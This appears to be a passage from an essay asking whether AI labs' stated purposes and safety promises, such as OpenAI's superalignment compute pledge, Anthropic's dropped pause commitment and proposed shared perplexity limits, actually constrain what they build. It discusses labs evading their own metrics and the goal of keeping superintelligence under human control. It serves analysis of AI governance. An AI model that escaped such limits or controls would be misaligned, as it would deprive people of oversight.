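The best reply comes from Gadinis, who uses Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to show what benefit status protects. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but he offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth, and they had a duty to shareholders to accept. In a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed the public's interest too. The status matters in the rare cases when directors want to turn down money and the law would otherwise stop them. None of the three companies has publicly faced such a case, so Lévesque's comparison couldn't have shown the effect.

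Even on this reply, the law mostly permits good conduct and seldom requires it. The reply also covers only pressure from shareholders. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that shareholders may not be the biggest threat to an AI company's mission, and points to the other groups around the company in the technology industry.

Suppliers including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it listed, all without ordinary votes. But some suppliers also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). There is no evidence that a supplier has used those rights to influence what Anthropic builds. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and $70.7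 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. It has the cash for that year, but after that, holding back a model for safety reasons could leave it without enough revenue to pay for computers it has already ordered, and neither the founders' votes nor the trust's directors could cancel those payments.

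## Do stated purposes constrain what labs build, or mainly make it acceptable?

The law seldom forces an AI company to follow its mission, so any constraint has to come mostly from people in and around the company. After decades of research, many sociologists think an organisation's official purpose helps its reputation more than it shapes its work. The opposing view is that a public promise changes behaviour because breaking it harms the organisation. AI labs have made enough specific promises since 2023 to test both views.

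### Purposes as ceremony

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic sceptical account, arguing that organisations adopt many of their goals, policies and departments because society expects them to, whether or not these help with the work. Meeting those expectations brings legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival. But following the official rules closely would often get in the way of the work, so managers let actual practice differ from the rules, which the paper calls decoupling. Goals become vague, managers count activities instead of results ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"), and both insiders and outsiders avoid inspecting the work too closely.

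Meyer and Rowan didn't regard this as fraud. They thought shared confidence in the official purpose might even be the best way to get people to work hard. A lab full of sincere believers can therefore be as decoupled as a cynical one, and evidence that a lab's leaders mean what they say doesn't count against the theory.

They expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. AI labs fit that condition only in part. A customer can tell in minutes whether a chatbot writes working code, but nobody can tell whether it has improved humanity's long-term prospects. The theory implies that a lab will manage its products more closely than the pursuit of its mission.

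Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that another kind of decoupling had become more common, in which an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but the policy does little for the goal. A lab could run every safety test it promised and still not know whether its model was safe. Bromley and Powell expected such organisations to grow more complicated, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their core goals. The labs do keep revising their safety policies, but they would also do this if they were honestly learning about a new technology.

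A company's practices can depart from its stated policies without anyone planning it. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice for different reasons. Some did so deliberately, while in others the gap emerged from local decisions that nobody coordinated.

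"Ethics washing" is a more hostile term. In the literature reviewed in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, it describes companies that treat ethics as a way to improve their reputation rather than a limit on what they do. Smith and colleagues add that it usually involves easy activities, such as publishing principles, but that publishing principles is only ethics washing if the company then fails to put them into regular practice.

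Sociologists of technology have a less obvious reason to doubt that stated purposes restrain labs. In the 1990s, the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente described how promises about a technology attract money and allies, then become requirements because the people who invested expect results. On this account, a company's promises commit it to building what it promised. A lab that has raised billions of dollars for superintelligence will therefore find it much harder to give up building it than to break a promise to be careful.

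### How a public promise could bind

People who think stated purposes do constrain labs argue that a mission attracts employees who believe in it and may refuse to work on, or resign over, projects that contradict it. Critics can also quote the mission against the company. When Google employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, they cited the company's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", in their letter. A company that abandons a promise may also lose the trust it gained by making it.

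| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony | Vague goals, and little inspection of results | A lab lets outsiders check its work and publish what they find |
| Means that don't serve the end | Labs carry out promised practices without getting closer to the goal | A promised practice stops or changes a risky product |
| Ethics washing | Labs keep cheap promises and break expensive ones | A lab keeps an expensive promise |
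| Technological promises | Labs keep promises to build and drop promises to hold back | A lab holds back a product it could sell |
| Binding purposes | Labs keep promises at some cost, or pay heavily for breaking them | A lab drops a promise and loses little |

Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use is the best evidence against the charge of ethics washing, and Microsoft's withdrawal of some services from an Israeli military unit is a smaller example. But both are single decisions that attracted attention because they were unusual.

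### The White House commitments

A broader test comes from the eight voluntary commitments that 15 AI companies made to the White House in 2023, including on safety testing, security and research on society's greatest challenges. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

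The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps promote them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. The disclosures of 11 companies earned no points for protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

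This seems to fit the ethics-washing account, since companies did best on what was cheap or helped sales. But companies have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights and good security reasons not to describe how, so their silence about it probably doesn't mean they neglect it. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. The average score for the commitment to label AI-made audio and images was 92 per cent, largely because companies that make neither passed automatically. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

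It is also unclear whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed first scored 69 per cent on average, and the eight that joined two months later scored 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments. If so, OpenAI's high score mostly shows that it promised to do what it was already doing. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment, which is the evidence needed to call it a constraint.

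### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made a much more precise promise in July 2023. It announced a team to work on "superalignment", meaning methods for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

The promise covered a fixed amount of compute, because it applied only to what OpenAI had secured "so far". If OpenAI had secured an amount *C* by July 2023 and ended up using 10*C* over the four years, it could keep its promise with 0.2*C*, or 2 per cent of what it used. The pledge still went far beyond a vague statement of values, because it committed a scarce and expensive resource to the mission.

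The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to the 20 per cent it had been promised.

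OpenAI could fairly say that the four years end only in July 2027 and that alignment research by other teams should count. It could support both points by publishing how much computing power this research has received. Anthropic has begun to publish such figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power.

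If Fortune's sources were right, the pledge failed even though the mechanisms that should have enforced it were all operating. OpenAI had attracted staff who cared about the promise, they resigned when they thought it was broken, and critics had an exact figure to quote. The company lost some respected researchers but didn't change course, and its business kept growing. Leike moved to Anthropic, so his departure may mainly have strengthened a competitor's safety research.

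### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's board had more formal power to enforce a mission than any other lab's board, because its directors served a nonprofit and had no duty to investors. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. According to the letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

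The directors had a reasonable case on paper. OpenAI's Charter gave the company a primary duty to humanity, and that duty may sometimes require it to accept its own ruin. But nearly all the people the mission had helped attract disagreed. Many of them probably believed OpenAI was humanity's best chance of getting AI right. They were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned on 22 November.

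It is not clear that this was the moment when OpenAI chose money over safety, though critics often describe it that way. The directors never publicly accused Altman of breaking the Charter. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that they had acted because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which suggests that trust and safety were hard to separate.

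*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* cites Altman's return as evidence that governance is unsound if people can overturn it by applying pressure. The case also suggests that committed staff won't always enforce a mission. OpenAI's employees stood to lose a great deal if their board won, whereas Google's employees lost nothing by opposing Project Maven in 2018. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that staff are more likely to defend a purpose when doing so threatens one contract than when it threatens the company.

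### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it several times since. The policy was an early example of what Holden Karnofsky, then a philanthropist and now at Anthropic, called "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that this form is appealing because people who disagree about how soon the dangers will arrive can still agree on how to respond. In the policy's first version, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its protections could handle.

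The policy affected at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, so it added filters and tighter security. The filters took engineering work and blocked some legitimate questions. However, Anthropic met its own security standard partly by relaxing it shortly before the launch, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

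In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A later version of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that the company cited collective action problems. A company that paused alone would leave development to rivals that hadn't. TIME reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish more about the risks of its models.

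There is a case for the change. If a company has promised to stop a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars when a model crosses a line, people inside it have a strong reason to decide that the model hasn't. The researcher Jonas Schuett has warned that the cost of pausing encourages superficial compliance. A company that openly withdraws a promise it doesn't expect to keep does less damage than one that leaves it in place and fudges the tests. But outsiders can no longer rely on the most demanding promise any leading lab had made about its own development, while Anthropic kept its staff and customers.

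In the same month, Anthropic accepted the loss of the Pentagon's business to keep its two limits on military use. The company seems to act on its principles in some cases but not all. One plausible explanation is that refusing the Pentagon meant losing only a customer, while an indefinite pause would have meant losing its place among the leading labs, which Anthropic considers essential to its mission.

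Since then Anthropic has allowed more inspection than Meyer and Rowan would have predicted. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators examined internal evidence on how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

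That is better than having labs define safety, test themselves and interpret the results, a feature of voluntary commitments that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises. METR was also allowed to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic plans to go further by giving evaluators from several organisations access like that of its internal risk teams.

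### Public language and private influence

Researchers have also looked for decoupling in the companies' own documents, with less convincing results. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* examined 424 articles on OpenAI's website from 2015 to mid-2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it just once. OpenAI had labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used such a word in the text. The researchers conclude that OpenAI engages in significant ethics washing.

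Those numbers don't seem to support this conclusion, since a company that used ethics to polish its reputation would presumably mention it more often. OpenAI's website focused on safety instead, using "safe" and related words 687 times in 2024. The researchers argue more convincingly that this vocabulary favours engineers over people who study injustice or represent affected communities.

George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) summarises a study of the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson found that none of the four explained on its website how responsible AI shaped its chatbot or who was accountable for harm. This finding is useful because customers might reasonably want that information. They also found that words about responsible AI made up 0.004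 per cent of the technical documents from three of the companies. That is weak evidence, because a technical document can describe a safety test without using any of those words. The chatbots' vague answers about fairness are also weak evidence, because a chatbot is not a reliable source on its own training.

The companies' research is a better place to look for work that doesn't serve their stated purposes. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies concentrated increasingly on testing and aligning models before release. Only 4 per cent of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise in use, such as medical advice, misinformation or a chatbot's power to persuade. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company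 has little reason to publicise the harm its products do. But the figure for the universities, which don't sell chatbots, was only 6 per cent. Part of the explanation must be that academics can't see how people use the products, whereas the companies can and so have less excuse for neglecting these problems.

Inside companies, written principles seem to help. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, respondents whose organisations had responsible-AI principles were more likely to report each of the eight practices it covered, such as bias testing and audits. Those with a policy on generative AI had 14.44 times the odds of testing models by attacking them, though the difference in likelihood is smaller. If 5 per cent of people without a policy did such testing, this ratio would imply about 43 per cent of similar people with one, or nearly nine times as many.

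The survey can't show that the principles caused the difference, because careful organisations are more likely both to write principles and to test. Most respondents also worked outside the AI labs. But the interviews suggest that a principle that leaders support could give product managers permission to raise concerns when they are under pressure to ship quickly. The product managers described themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards that their leaders have set. They can therefore help enforce a purpose, but not one that their leaders have abandoned.

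OpenAI's Sarah Yager has worked under these conditions since June 2026, when she became the company's first lead for human rights and responsible deployment. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*, reports that Yager hesitated to take the job because she suspected it might be a branding exercise. She has since brought in international experts to test how OpenAI's models respond to high-stakes military prompts, and engineers adjusted the models as a result. She said nobody had done this before. If her account is right, someone hired partly to reassure the public has changed a product, though she has not said that she could stop a sale.

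### "Others will build it anyway"

Anthropic and OpenAI both started with the idea that careful people should build advanced AI because less careful people will build it otherwise. This argument now appears in almost every decision to relax a promise, so it is important to know when it holds.

Suppose the world faces a risk *R* of an AI disaster if a particular lab stays out. If the lab takes part, it adds some risk *a*, both from its own models and because its rivals speed up to compete. It also removes some risk *b*, through safety research that others use, higher standards or better laws. The total becomes

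*R* + *a* − *b*,

so joining the race makes the world safer only if *b* is greater than *a*. The claim that others will build it anyway is mostly a claim about *R*. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that *b* is greater than *a*.

It does affect *a* somewhat. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model next week, a careful lab adds little danger by releasing its own today. But the rival could probably do much of the same safety research, so *b* is smaller too. Labs seldom estimate either number, and doing so would be hard.

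The events of 2022 support both sides. Anthropic had an early version of Claude that spring and didn't release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, so Anthropic's restraint didn't prevent a race. But ChatGPT's success alarmed Google's managers, who reportedly declared a "code red" and hurried to release AI products.

The argument is also self-reinforcing, because each lab is one of the "others" its rivals worry about. Whether labs can escape this cycle depends on what each one wants. Here is an invented set of preferences, where 4 is a lab's favorite outcome.

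| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | 4 | 1 |
| Lab continues | 3 | 2 |

A lab with these preferences will pause if it is sure that its rival will, so the two need only a reliable way to check on each other. But if the lab would rather win alone, so that the 3 becomes a 5, it will continue whatever its rival does, and somebody must also punish labs that continue. Leaders who say they would slow down if everyone did are claiming to have the first set of preferences. Outsiders can find out whether that is true only by offering them a verifiable deal.

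The argument justifies an exception when it identifies a particular threat and when the exception ends. OpenAI came fairly close to this in its April 2025 safety framework. It said it might relax its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly and checking that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall danger. OpenAI would judge whether it had met these conditions, but critics would at least know which rival to examine and what evidence to ask for.

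Without such terms, a lab can never breach its purpose. It has to catch up if it is behind and keep its lead if it is ahead, in both cases so that careful people have influence. Any product that pays for computing power then serves safety, and so does any military contract that keeps out a less careful supplier. A purpose that permits the same decision whatever the facts are isn't guiding that decision. Google employees made a similar objection in their 2018 letter, writing that Microsoft's and Amazon's work for the Pentagon didn't make such work any less risky for Google.

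Anthropic's revised policy falls between these cases. It names two conditions for a delay, so the company could in principle break it. But no lab is clearly ahead in a close race, so the first condition may not be met when competition is most dangerous. Anthropic's leaders also decide for themselves whether either condition is met.

### A proposal for shared limits

In late 2026 the labs began to discuss joint restraint. OpenAI had already softened its own plans. In October 2025 it had aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) expected only that by that date AI systems would do a significant share of the research alongside people. The Decoder noted that the change might have technical or social reasons. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, also called for an international body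 that could slow down the most advanced development if necessary. That September, Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems would improve their successors without people.

In November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits with a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Altman and Greg Brockman published the two principles behind the idea: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and labs should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to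 Keep Humans in Control*), and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. Before each token in a passage, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Its loss *L* is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens, and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. A lab would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

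Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss figures over time, welcomed OpenAI's data and offered to work on shared measures. But he also saw drawbacks to using loss as a limit. It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve scientific problems and write code. A lab that had reached the limit could therefore stop pretraining and put its remaining computing power into reinforcement learning, which would make its model more capable without changing its official score.

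Kaplan warns that a limit on loss might not serve its purpose, since every lab could respect it and still build a system that nobody can control. The objection to OpenAI's measure is convenient for a competitor, but he published data that Anthropic had kept private, which labs rarely do. The exchange is more useful than most arguments about missions because it concerns a number that someone else could check.

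OpenAI's two principles don't set a level at which anyone must stop, and the company expects the limits to loosen as safety techniques improve. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on education technology, read the principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His reading is too harsh if the company adds numbers to them and lets outsiders verify those numbers, but without numbers it would be hard to refute.

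The labs' lobbying gives people another reason to wait for details. When OpenAI published an earlier set of policy ideas in April, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI told Fortune that the suggestions on auditing and incident reporting were a real improvement. But he contrasted them with the work of Leading the Future, a pro-industry political group whose biggest donor has been Brockman. A company that believes competition prevents it from acting alone should want a law that binds its competitors too, and could show this by supporting such a law when legislators are about to vote on it.

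Dario Amodei has asked for legislation more directly. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines Amodei's proposals, which include outside auditing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These would address the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it gave up its promise to pause. They would also make it much harder for Anthropic, or anyone else, to use that problem as an excuse.
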